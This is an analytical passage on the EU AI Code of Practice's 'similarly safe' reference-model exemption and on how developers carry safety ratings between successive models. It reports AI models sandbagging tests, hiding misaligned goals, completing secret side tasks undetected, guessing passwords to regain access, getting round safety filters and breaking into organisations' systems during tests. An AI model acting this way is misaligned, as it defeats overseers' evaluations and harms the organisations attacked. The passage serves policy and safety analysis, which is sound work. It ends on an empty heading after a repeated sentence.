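This is close to the argument from a safety record, except that it doesn't require a record. The Code sets no minimum period of use or number of users for a reference model. Once a company has assessed a model, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, the model can serve as a reference, even if it has no customers yet. The company's assessment replaces premises 1 and 2, which rely on past use.

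The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The European Commission's chapter lists four that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A model can count as similarly safe for one of these risks and not for another.

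According to the chapter's glossary, a "model" in these comparisons means a single version, and versions of one model can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. EU law treats versions A and B as one model, but under this definition the developer would have to compare version B, including its tools, with the original version A.

### What makes a model a reference

A reference model has to meet three conditions. It must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model. And there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

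The required knowledge includes the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (such as the tools it can use) and safeguards. The Code assumes a company knows enough about any model it developed. It assumes the same about another developer's model if the company has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. This effectively rules out a rival's closed model. Even a model that anyone can download may not qualify, because a full assessment can also draw on details of the training data, which many developers keep private.

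The assumption about a company's own models is generous, because a company can know exactly how it trained a model without knowing how the model will behave. OpenAI built GPT-4o and tested the April 2025 update before release, but still missed the update's sycophancy.

Past harm counts only under the condition about other reasonable grounds. If people had used version A in a serious attack, its developer could no longer cite version A as a reference for cyberattacks. But a model with no reported harm meets this condition even if nobody has looked for harm.

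### What the new model has to match

The comparison begins with risk scenarios, which are specific ways a risk could lead to harm. The new model fails the test if the company reasonably foresees any scenario for it that is materially different from those for the reference model. For example, it would fail if the reference model could only explain how to attack a power grid and the new model could carry out the attack itself.

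The new model must also be tested on light-weight benchmarks, which are quick tests of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. It must score no higher than the reference model on each one, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase if it does not materially raise the risk.

Some tolerance is necessary because scores vary by chance. Suppose two equally capable versions are tested on ten independent benchmarks, with no tied scores. The new version has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so the chance that it scores higher on none of them is only about 1 in 1,000.

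Finally, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that the company could reasonably foresee materially raising the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially higher. If the company knew that version B refused fewer requests for malware than version A, version B would fail the test for cyberattack risk even if it matched version A's benchmark scores.

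The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model. The Code gives no figure. Suppose both versions answer about 60 percent of questions correctly on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If their scores are identical, the new version could still be up to about 3.6 percentage points better, using a one-sided 95 percent confidence limit. To be 95 percent sure that it is no better, the company would need it to score about 3.6 points lower. With 10,000 questions, 1.1 points would be enough. A company could reduce this uncertainty by comparing the two versions' answers question by question, but equal scores on a short test leave little safety margin.

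The safety margin covers the benchmark scores, the known differences and what the company knows about the reference model, but not the judgement that the new model creates no new scenario. That judgement may be the hardest to get right.

### What the company can skip

A company decides for itself whether its model is similarly safe. It does not need the AI Office's approval first. The status then relaxes five duties:

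| Duty | When the relief applies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model before release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe | The company's own tests, and an explanation of why no outsider took part |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release | For each risk on which the model is similarly safe | Other monitoring, such as user feedback and incident reports |
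| Update the AI Office's report on the company's most capable models every six months | Only if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk | An update whenever something materially undermines the case for accepting the risks |
| Publish a summary of the model's report | If the model is similarly safe | The full report to the AI Office |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | Only if all the company's models are similarly safe | The full framework to the AI Office |

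It's unclear whether a model must be similarly safe for every risk before the company can skip the public summary of its report. The Code explicitly requires this for skipping the six-monthly updates but not for skipping the summary. A company could argue that one risk is enough, but it could then withhold information about a cyber risk because the model was similarly safe for manipulation. The Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favours requiring similar safety for every risk. Even without this exemption, companies have to publish summaries only where doing so is needed to reduce risks, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes.

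The company must still identify the model's risks, run its own state-of-the-art evaluations, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must also maintain safeguards, report serious incidents, and explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions.

The main loss is outside scrutiny. Independent evaluators may never see the model, and the public may never see a summary of the results, so the AI Office could be the only outsider able to check the comparison. Even the AI Office may not see the comparison until after release, because a company acting in good faith can send its full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one, and the interim report doesn't have to include the case for treating the model as similarly safe.

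The independent experts who chaired the chapter's drafting thought the AI Office needed far more staff. In a statement published with the final chapter, they supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. A small unit could easily overlook a doubtful comparison in a long report.

### From derived models to similar ones

This relief was originally narrower. Measure II.4.2 of the Code's third draft, which the Commission released on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), covered "safely derived models". *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template that the evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the third draft, shows how a company might have used the measure. The company could omit some or all of the usual process if it made minor modifications to a model it had already assessed and the reasons for accepting the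 original model's risk clearly applied to the modified one.

Under the final chapter, the new model doesn't have to be derived from the reference model. A company could train a small model from scratch and compare it with last year's flagship. Test results are a better criterion than whether a modification looks minor, because small training changes can have large effects on safety. But two models from the same pre-training run probably share much of their dangerous knowledge, and unrelated models with equal scores may not, so the final rule depends more on the benchmarks.

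The case for some relief of this kind is strong. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft, welcomed Measure II.4.2 for avoiding duplicated work on derived models. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, went further and argued that outside evaluation should be voluntary, because few experts can assess systemic risks in a model and the standards for such tests are immature. It proposed encouraging outside evaluation before release only when a model added risk compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise itself, and qualified evaluators were available.

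The final chapter keeps outside evaluation as the default but makes exceptions for similarly safe models and for companies that search early but can't find qualified evaluators. The shortage of experts makes the first exception easier to defend. The Code suggests that most evaluations need at least 20 business days. Suppose a company releases a materially changed version every month and a separate team evaluates each of the four listed risks. That comes to 960 business days of evaluation a year, or full-time work for about four teams. Fifteen such companies would need about 60 teams. If most new versions were cheaper or slightly adjusted copies of models that evaluators had already tested, the teams could learn more by spending longer on the few that were substantially different.

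The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The drafting chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed this figure within a few years, and many of those will be much less capable than the best models available. A lighter process for them could free evaluators and regulators to concentrate on the most capable models.

The exemption covers only models that score no higher than their reference model, or slightly higher. A new flagship will usually not qualify, because its developer has tried to make it more capable. This condition limits the exemption's danger better than the draft's emphasis on minor modifications, which could have included a small change that made a model much more capable.

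Small companies may benefit less than large ones, though. An established developer can compare a new model with its own older ones, but a newcomer has none and can't see enough of a rival's closed model to use it as a reference. It would have to use another developer's model whose weights and other details it could obtain, or fully assess its own first model.

### Version B, one risk at a time

Suppose version A has passed a full assessment and meets the conditions for a reference model, and its developer now wants to treat version B as similarly safe. Whether the developer can do so depends on how version B compares with version A.

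| Systemic risk | What version A could do | What the tools let version B do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Write advice and code for a person to use | Find and attack live systems itself | Fails: new scenarios, and probably higher scores |
| Loss of control | Produce misleading text | Run programs, copy files and get around restrictions | Fails: new scenarios |
| Harmful manipulation | Write persuasive messages for a person to send | Research people online and message them from users' accounts | Fails: new scenarios |
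| CBRN | Answer from what it learned in training | Search the scientific literature and run specialised software | Probably fails: higher scores with tools |

A developer would gain little by arguing that version B's tools don't count as a known difference. The condition about known differences lists capabilities, propensities and safeguards, but not affordances, the category that includes access to tools. However, tools create new scenarios, and the condition also covers any other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

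The developer also couldn't avoid the problem by testing version B without its tools, because the Code requires evaluations to match how people are expected to use the model, including equivalent tools and scaffolding. If better scaffolding raised scores on a cyber benchmark as much as it did on ARC Prize's puzzle games, version B would far exceed the permitted margin.

CBRN is the closest case because the two versions share a pre-training run and probably much of the same scientific knowledge. If the developer had given version B access only to users' calendars, it might well count as similarly safe for CBRN, since that access would hardly help anyone make a weapon. This assumes that the further training hadn't weakened version B's refusals or improved its scientific skills. Version B might still fail for loss of control, because it could take actions that version A couldn't. Judging each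 risk separately lets the developer skip the outside CBRN evaluation and still have outsiders examine what version B does with people's calendars.

The developer could also release version B as a chat model first. Without tools, it might count as similarly safe for all four risks. But adding the tools later would be a deliberate material change, so the developer would need a new assessment before offering them. The developer would have had fewer duties for a few months, but it couldn't use the chat release to justify releasing the version with tools.

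If version B fails the comparison, the developer needs outside evaluators and has to meet the other duties in full. Failing doesn't show that version B is dangerous or stop the developer from releasing it.

### Models admitted by date

A model can become a reference without passing the Code's assessment if it was on the market before the chapter was published. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the publication date as 10 July 2025. The drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at that time. Each company could use its own model as a reference, as long as there were no reasonable grounds to believe its risks were unacceptable.

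This resembles the American 510(k) route for medical devices. Premise 5 requires someone to have judged the old model's risk acceptable, but for a model admitted by date, the Code requires only that there be no good reason to think the risk is unacceptable. That condition is easier to meet when nobody has examined the model closely.

The exception made sense when the Code appeared in July 2025. No model had yet completed the Code's assessment, so without older models there would have been nothing to compare a new one with. The exception has since become less useful for flagship models, because a leading model released in late 2026 will score well above any model from mid-2025.

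It remains useful for smaller, cheaper models that have only recently matched those older flagships. Suppose such a model causes serious harm at the same rate per conversation as an old flagship, but its low price attracts ten times as many conversations. It would cause ten times as much harm, although its benchmark scores were no higher. The Code lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk, so a company should consider this when deciding whether there are other grounds for concern.

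If a company retrained a mid-2025 model in 2026, it might claim that the retrained version still qualifies by date, because EU law treats both versions as one model. Under the glossary, the retrained version probably does not qualify, because a "model" in these comparisons is a single version and the 2026 version was not on the market in July 2025. The drafting chairs recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years. The first review would be a good time to remove the exception for older models, because by then companies should have plenty of fully assessed models to use instead.

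### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

The benchmark condition covers only capabilities, so, like a capability profile, it can't detect when a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions, a test of scientific knowledge or coding skill might have shown no change.

The company would have to detect such a change under the condition about known differences, but a company that ran no behavioural tests could honestly say that it knew of none. Its remaining duties reduce this danger. The more its case for accepting the risk depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them, including against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. A company that tested them properly would probably notice refusals weakening as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But if it ran the tests badly, the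 exemption would mean that no independent evaluator repeated them.

Even the capability benchmarks are weak evidence about harm. In its template, METR suggests existing benchmarks for cyber and CBRN risks but warns that their scores don't clearly map to a model's capacity for real-world harm. For manipulation, METR calls its own risk threshold vague and tells companies to name specific benchmarks if they can.

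In March 2025, Hugging Face objected more broadly that cyberattacks were the only one of the four risks that developers could measure and reduce in a well-grounded way. It also called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. That dismissal is hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face itself. But the objection about measurement still matters, because without good tests for a risk, a more dangerous model can get the same score as a safer one.

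A benchmark can also be so easy that it doesn't distinguish two capable models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored the same on AISI's simulated company network if AISI had counted only successes. But AISI also recorded times, and the newer model was much faster, which would matter to a defender trying to stop an attack. OpenAI couldn't properly ignore this, because it would be a known difference in capability.

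A low score can also be misleading because a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. This would help the new model pass the benchmark condition, which requires it to score no higher than the reference. The Code requires evaluators to use techniques that minimise sandbagging, such as fine-tuning the model to bring out its full abilities. That is sensible, but it adds a lot of work to a test meant to be light-weight.

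### Ten small steps

The allowance for minor increases could let capabilities drift upwards over a series of comparisons. Suppose a fully assessed model scores 60 percent on a cyber benchmark and its successor scores 62. The company considers the two-point increase minor and treats the successor as similarly safe. It then uses the successor as the reference for a third model, which scores 64. If this continues, the tenth successor will score 80 percent, 20 points above the fully assessed model, even though no single step exceeded two points.

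Risk could rise much more than the scores do. Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and the benchmark score is the chance of success at each stage. The original model completes the whole attack with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Its first successor completes it about 0.8 percent of the time, and the tenth about 10.7 percent, nearly 18 times as often as the original. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because a model can retry a failed stage and a defender can interrupt the attack. Even so, a company can't tell whether a two-point increase is minor without estimating its effect on risk.

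Drift like this is possible only if a similarly safe model can itself become a reference model. The Code's wording can be read either way on this point.

On the permissive reading, a model that was exempted from outside evaluation can still serve as a reference model. A reference model must have completed the full assessment process, and that process exempts similarly safe models from outside evaluation. A company that used the exemption has therefore done everything the process required. It has also determined that the risks are acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office.

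On the strict reading, a model that skipped part of the process has not completed it in full. If a reference model loses its status, the company may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the process for the model that relied on it, which implies that a skipped evaluation is a missing part of the full process. The strict reading also fits the Code's purpose better, because otherwise a long series of models could pass without outsiders testing any of them.

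The strict reading seems more convincing, but a company could reasonably defend the other. Under the strict reading, the company would have to compare the tenth successor with the original model. The 20-point difference would then be obvious, and the company would need a full assessment before it could use any of the successors as a reference.

Even a model that qualifies as a safe reference model may never have been tested by anyone outside the company. A company can complete the Code's full process without independent evaluators if it looked for them and found none, and a model that qualifies by its release date may never have been assessed under the Code.

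The Code also limits drift in a way that doesn't depend on the reference model. For each of the four listed risks, the company must define measurable tiers of risk and decide, with a safety margin, whether each new model's risk is acceptable. If the next tier began at 75 percent on the cyber benchmark, the eighth successor, at 76, would reach it no matter how similar it was to the seventh. The company would then need whatever safeguards it had planned for that tier. This helps, but the company sets the tiers itself, and drift below the next tier could still raise the risk considerably.

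The AI Office could limit drift further by asking companies to report how far each model is from the last one that independent evaluators tested. With a limit of three points, the first successor would pass at 62 percent and the second would fail at 64. Congress similarly guarded against drift in AI-enabled medical devices by tying comparisons to the version the FDA reviewed.

### When a reference model loses its status

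If new evidence shows that a reference model wasn't safe enough, the company has six months to deal with any model that relied on it. The company must either find another suitable reference or treat the model as subject to the whole Code and complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped.

Suppose version B has no tools and its developer has treated it as similarly safe to version A. On 1 March, the developer learns that criminals have been using version A in serious cyberattacks. The developer could wait until the end of August to finish the outside evaluation of version B. But version B may have the same weakness, because it was supposed to resemble version A in the respects that matter, so outside testing would be most useful straight away.

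The company's other duties continue during the six months. If the attacks undermine the case for accepting version B's risks, the company must update its report within a reasonable time. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must reduce them before continuing, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. The six-month deadline therefore applies mainly to the missing evaluations and paperwork, but it still looks generous. One way to search for evaluators, according to the Code, is a public call open for 20 business days. A 20-day evaluation after that would bring the total to about two months. The other four months allow for negotiations and a shortage of evaluators, but a shorter deadline for serious incidents would be reasonable.

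A company could also switch to another reference model without investigating the fault. Version B might seem to qualify again if it scored no higher than some other assessed model, but the company would still have to consider whether the attacks gave it other grounds for concern about version B. An honest company would test version B for version A's weakness before choosing a new reference.

Delays could accumulate if similarly safe models can become references. Suppose version A was the reference for a second model, and the second model was the reference for a third. When version A loses its status, the six-month period starts for the second model only. If the second model turns out to be unsafe at the end of that period, another six-month period starts for the third. The third model could then go without an outside evaluation for a year after the fault in version A was discovered.

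### A wider class for bad news

The Code uses a second, looser standard of similarity for evidence of danger. A "similar model" is one that a company assumes has materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, based on the public or private information available to the company. The company doesn't need access to the model's weights, and the model doesn't have to carry systemic risk.

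Evidence about similar models can lead to more work in several ways:

- When a company identifies a model's risks, it must consider relevant information about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses (Measure 2.1).
- Serious incidents or near misses involving similar models can require it to reassess its whole safety framework, if they are likely to indicate that one of its own models has unacceptable risks (Measure 1.3).
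- They can also require it to update its report on a particular model, if they materially undermine the case for accepting that model's risks (Measure 7.6).
- If people use a similar model with certain tools, the company may have to test its own model with equivalent ones, unless it can rule out similar use (Appendix 3.2).

Suppose a rival's agent breaks into a hospital's computer system. The developer of version B knows little about how the rival trained its model, so it couldn't use that model as a safe reference. But if the two agents seem to have similar abilities and tools, the developer should check whether version B could also break into such a system.

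The difference between the two standards makes sense because missing a serious fault is much worse than doing an unnecessary review. Suppose missing one is 100 times as bad as doing a full review. Skipping the review is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is below 1 percent, so the company should be more than 99 percent sure that the models are alike before it relies on the reference. By the same arithmetic, a 1 percent chance that version B shares a rival's fault is enough to justify a review. The evidence on further training also supports having different standards, since faults seem more likely than good behaviour to carry over from one version to the next.

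A company benefits from emphasising the similarities between its models when it wants relief from the Code's requirements, and the differences when another model causes harm. The Code's glossary makes it harder to switch between the two positions, because its definition of similar models includes safe reference models and similarly safe models. A developer that used version A as the safe reference model for version B could not then dismiss an incident involving version A as irrelevant to version B.

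The wider standard still leaves companies room to avoid a review, because it depends on what a company assumes about another model. An incident requires a new framework assessment or report only if it casts enough doubt on the company's own conclusions. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* recommended removing the reporting of near misses on the grounds that their scope was unclear. The final version of the chapter kept them as possible grounds for review. This gives a company more warning about its own models, but the company will rarely learn of a rival's near misses unless the rival publishes them.

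## How developers carry safety evidence from one model to the next

The EU's Code sets conditions for comparing two models, but developers also have their own rules for deciding when a new model needs a full assessment. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Most releases are updates of an existing line, so these rules determine how often a company examines a model afresh rather than relying on its conclusions about an earlier one.

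### When a new model gets a full assessment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met that description if its results on automated tests in risky fields showed a gain worth at least four times the "effective compute", which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It also did so if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless a designated Anthropic executive decided otherwise.

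This rule limited drift because each new model was compared with the last fully assessed one. If two successive models each gained a factor of 2.5, the first would not trigger an assessment, but the second would, because its combined gain would be 6.25. However, the first condition, like the Code's benchmark condition, measured only capability, so weaker refusals alone would not have triggered an assessment before the six months were up.

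Anthropic replaced this approach in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal-only models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

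The policy gives no figure for "significantly", and an analysis in a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with each new model, counts as a public analysis. The baseline can therefore rise a little with every release without any single increase being significant. The regular Risk Report limits how long this can continue, because it must cover every released model within about six months. Anthropic may analyse similar models together in that report, but it must justify the grouping.

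Outside review is compulsory only when a Risk Report covers a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the report's public version leaves out information an outside researcher would need. A trust that helps to govern Anthropic can also ask for a review. In other cases, Anthropic is working towards outside review but hasn't promised it, so it may be the only one to check whether two models belong together.

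OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't already address. This includes every new frontier model and any significant change in how people can use an old one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The framework also applies to an incremental update if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capabilities. OpenAI has to run some tests to find that out, even for an update that ends up inheriting the old assessment.

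A lighter assessment can leave out much of a full one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company judged that Opus 5 did not advance beyond Mythos 5, an earlier and more restricted model, on biological and chemical risk, so it ran only automated tests in that field. It held no sessions in which experts tried to draw out dangerous help, and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic reasoned that such expensive work was unlikely to change the result.

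### Inheriting a danger rating

Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has not proved that its models can do this, but it treated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as CB-1 as a precaution. It treats Opus 5 the same way because Opus 5 is more capable overall. For models it treats as CB-1, Anthropic uses filters, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights.

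OpenAI has done much the same. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month later it gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating.

Applying an earlier model's danger rating to a new one is cautious because a mistake mostly causes inconvenience. If Opus 5 can't meaningfully help a novice, some biologists will run into unnecessary filters. Anthropic expects the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, to block some harmless cybersecurity work for this reason. A developer that wrongly assumes an earlier model's clean result still holds leaves those safeguards off. Abilities also tend to carry over from one version to the next, while restraint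 does so less reliably.

Even a danger rating can be less cautious than it looks, because the old safeguards may not be enough for a stronger model. If filters still stop 99 of every 100 dangerous answers, but the new model's dangerous answers are three times as likely to lead to a successful attack, the remaining risk triples while the rating stays the same. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the cyber filters because the model's cyber skills had improved.

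A company that assumes a new model has crossed a danger threshold may also stop measuring how dangerous the model is. Anthropic acknowledges that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less exactly whether a model has crossed it, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. That is reasonable for the threshold already assumed, but a model that has inherited one danger rating may be approaching the next, and the company needs new tests to detect this.

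### Inheriting a clean result

A model reaches Anthropic's next threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 fell short of CB-2 because it had judged that Mythos 5 fell short and that Opus 5 was the weaker model.

The automated tests didn't clearly show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. On a set of virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while the experts' average was 0.22. Opus 5 also did slightly better on some biological design tests. Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower based on how it handled long, open-ended work, where it often got stuck checking its own results.

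The main example was an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Two runs with an early version of Opus 5 failed, one delivering 17 unranked designs and the other nothing. These results suggest a difference between the models, but three runs are very few. If each run had a 50% chance of success regardless of the model, this pattern would still occur one time in eight.

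Anthropic had also seen Opus 5 check its work endlessly in other tasks, and its filters would apply to the model either way, so the conclusion may well be right. But Anthropic skipped the expert tests because Opus 5 did not seem to be at the frontier, and those tests would have been a good way to check whether it was. The ranking might also change without further training if better scaffolding stopped the endless checking.

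Google DeepMind's model cards sometimes rely on the dangerous-capability evaluations of a related model in the same family. This can save a lot of work when the related model is stronger, because a dangerous ability that the stronger model lacks is unlikely to appear in the weaker one. But the developer has to establish which model is stronger for each risk, and Opus 5 shows that two models can be hard to rank. Being less capable also doesn't show that the weaker model refuses harmful requests as reliably.

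### Past deployments as evidence against hidden goals

Anthropic relies on past use most openly when it assesses the risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with people's decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. The company is particularly concerned about "coherent misaligned goals", harmful aims that a model hides and pursues consistently across many situations.

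*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, found that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low, though not fully negligible. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, but its full text (Anthropic, 2025) also set conditions under which the conclusion would cover later models, and Claude Opus 4.1 met them. METR, which had access to the redacted passages, agreed with the overall rating. The report mostly described the evidence as of 20 August, more than two months before publication. Anthropic's current policy limits that gap to 30 days, which matters if people apply the result to newer models.

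Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the argument from past use in more detail. People had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models widely, including for important work. If any of those models had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic wrote, "we would likely expect to have seen warning signs indicating this", and nobody had seen any. Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities, so Anthropic concluded that it was very unlikely to have such goals either.

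This argument relies on the premises that warning signs would have come to light (premise 1), that use was wide enough for them to appear (premise 2), and that the two models are alike (premise 3). Premise 4 has less direct support, since Anthropic knows more about how its own staff use the models than about how other people do. Premise 5 is Anthropic's judgement that a very low risk is acceptable.

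Anthropic warns that this is "not a fully general form of argument" and can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. Anthropic also found no sign of dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 in its tests or its monitoring of early use, and it argues that the model wasn't capable of hiding them from such tests. To check whether training could have rewarded power-seeking, it had the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, rate nearly all the training tasks for this on a scale from 0 to 100, and none scored above 18. Using the older model to check the newer one's training is practical, but it's another way the case depends on the older model being trustworthy.

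A model might also conceal its goals for months because it has too much to lose if it is caught, and Anthropic concedes that a clean record would then prove little. How much the record is worth depends on how likely a misaligned model is to show warning signs. If someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an earlier model had hidden goals, a year of use without a warning sign should lower that estimate only slightly if a model with hidden goals would probably have shown none anyway.

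| Chance that a misaligned model would show a warning sign | Chance of hidden goals after a clean year |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 4.5 percent |

The clean year lowers the suspicion tenfold in the first row but hardly at all in the last. More conversations don't help much if the model behaves well in all of them for the same reason. The argument therefore gets weaker as models get better at concealment, even if every record stays clean. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

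Anthropic also infers from past models that its training tends to produce models without dangerous goals. Each model again counts as one case for that claim, so even if a dozen models had no such goals, the 95 percent upper limit on the share of models with them would be about 22 percent. Most of the confidence has to come from what Anthropic knows about its training and from tests of the new model.

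Anthropic gave the argument less weight when the next model differed more. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) noted that the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases. The company still thought the record gave some evidence, because the two models were alike in the parts of their development that matter most for alignment. It removed some of the supporting detail from the public version to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders can't fully check how similar the models are.

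For the same reason, Anthropic also discounted evidence from its attempts to train misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to its normal training hadn't readily produced subtle or consistent misalignment, but the models it used were much less capable, so it had limited confidence that the finding applied to Mythos Preview. It rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Because it had kept the model from general release, it left use by outsiders out of the assessment.

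### From "very low" to "low"

Over the next few months, Anthropic carried this rating forward from model to model.

| Model | Date in 2026 | What Anthropic compared it with | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Opus 4.5, similar in training and capabilities | Very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview | April | Opus 4.6, with less weight on the comparison | Very low, but higher than before |
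| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Mythos Preview, which was more capable | Unchanged |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Fable 5, which was at least as capable overall | Unchanged |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September | The company's August Risk Report | Low |

Anthropic (2026) reasoned that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Mythos Preview and that the risk of a catastrophe remained low with its current safeguards. The Opus 5 card similarly concludes that the model's risk was very low, based on Fable 5's very low risk. It reports that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, showed no new worrying tendencies and was no better at concealment in ways that weakened the evidence.

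As well as making the comparison, Anthropic tested Opus 5 directly, and the model got the best scores so far on its automated audit of behaviour. In internal use, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored responses. In one case, an early version that had been logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic saw these as attempts to finish the user's task, not as signs of a hidden goal.

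Six days after the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic disclosed that other Anthropic models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. According to its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the models were online. As is normal in such tests, the models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's public models have.

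In August, Anthropic raised its general estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the new rating on 1 September, and Claude Opus 5.5 is also rated "low".

Anthropic said it made the change because what it had learned about earlier models had left it less certain. Mythos 5.1 did do slightly worse than Opus 5 in the behavioural audit, but Anthropic did not give that as the reason, so the change does not by itself show that the newer models are more dangerous. Anthropic's reason also applies to Opus 5, which means the "very low" estimate in the July card is outdated. When a company carries a rating from one model to the next, it has to apply any later correction to every model that received the rating.

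According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, and that its evidence would "likely still support" a rating of "very low". That position is defensible, because a model could attack a real company without having a hidden goal if it believed it was in a simulation. But the incidents took months to become public, which is evidence against premise 1, so the absence of other warning signs should now count for less.

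The Next Web also reports that contractors held 133 million chats without the filters that block dangerous biology. An access path to some of Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without those filters. Anthropic closed it on the day it found out, and nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. Even if none of the contractors' chats led to harm, they would be weak evidence of how the model would respond to people trying to build a weapon, because contractors have a job to do and few reasons to try.

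METR has agreed to investigate the break-ins independently, for eight weeks at first. Its staff can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation is a much better test of premise 1 than another month without reported incidents, because the investigators can look for problems that nobody has reported.

Outside commentators disagree about how reassuring a clean safety record is. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that risk keeps rising because capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, and that the lack of a disaster offsets this only modestly. The calculation about hidden goals supports him if concealment is getting easier. But he also reasons from earlier models when the change seems small. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that OpenAI model, he thought it was unlikely to pose big new risks,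 partly because its alignment seemed similar to that of its predecessors.

One reviewer of an OpenAI model thought it was unlikely to pose big new risks, partly because its alignment seemed similar to its predecessors'.

### Safety cases that rest on a comparison

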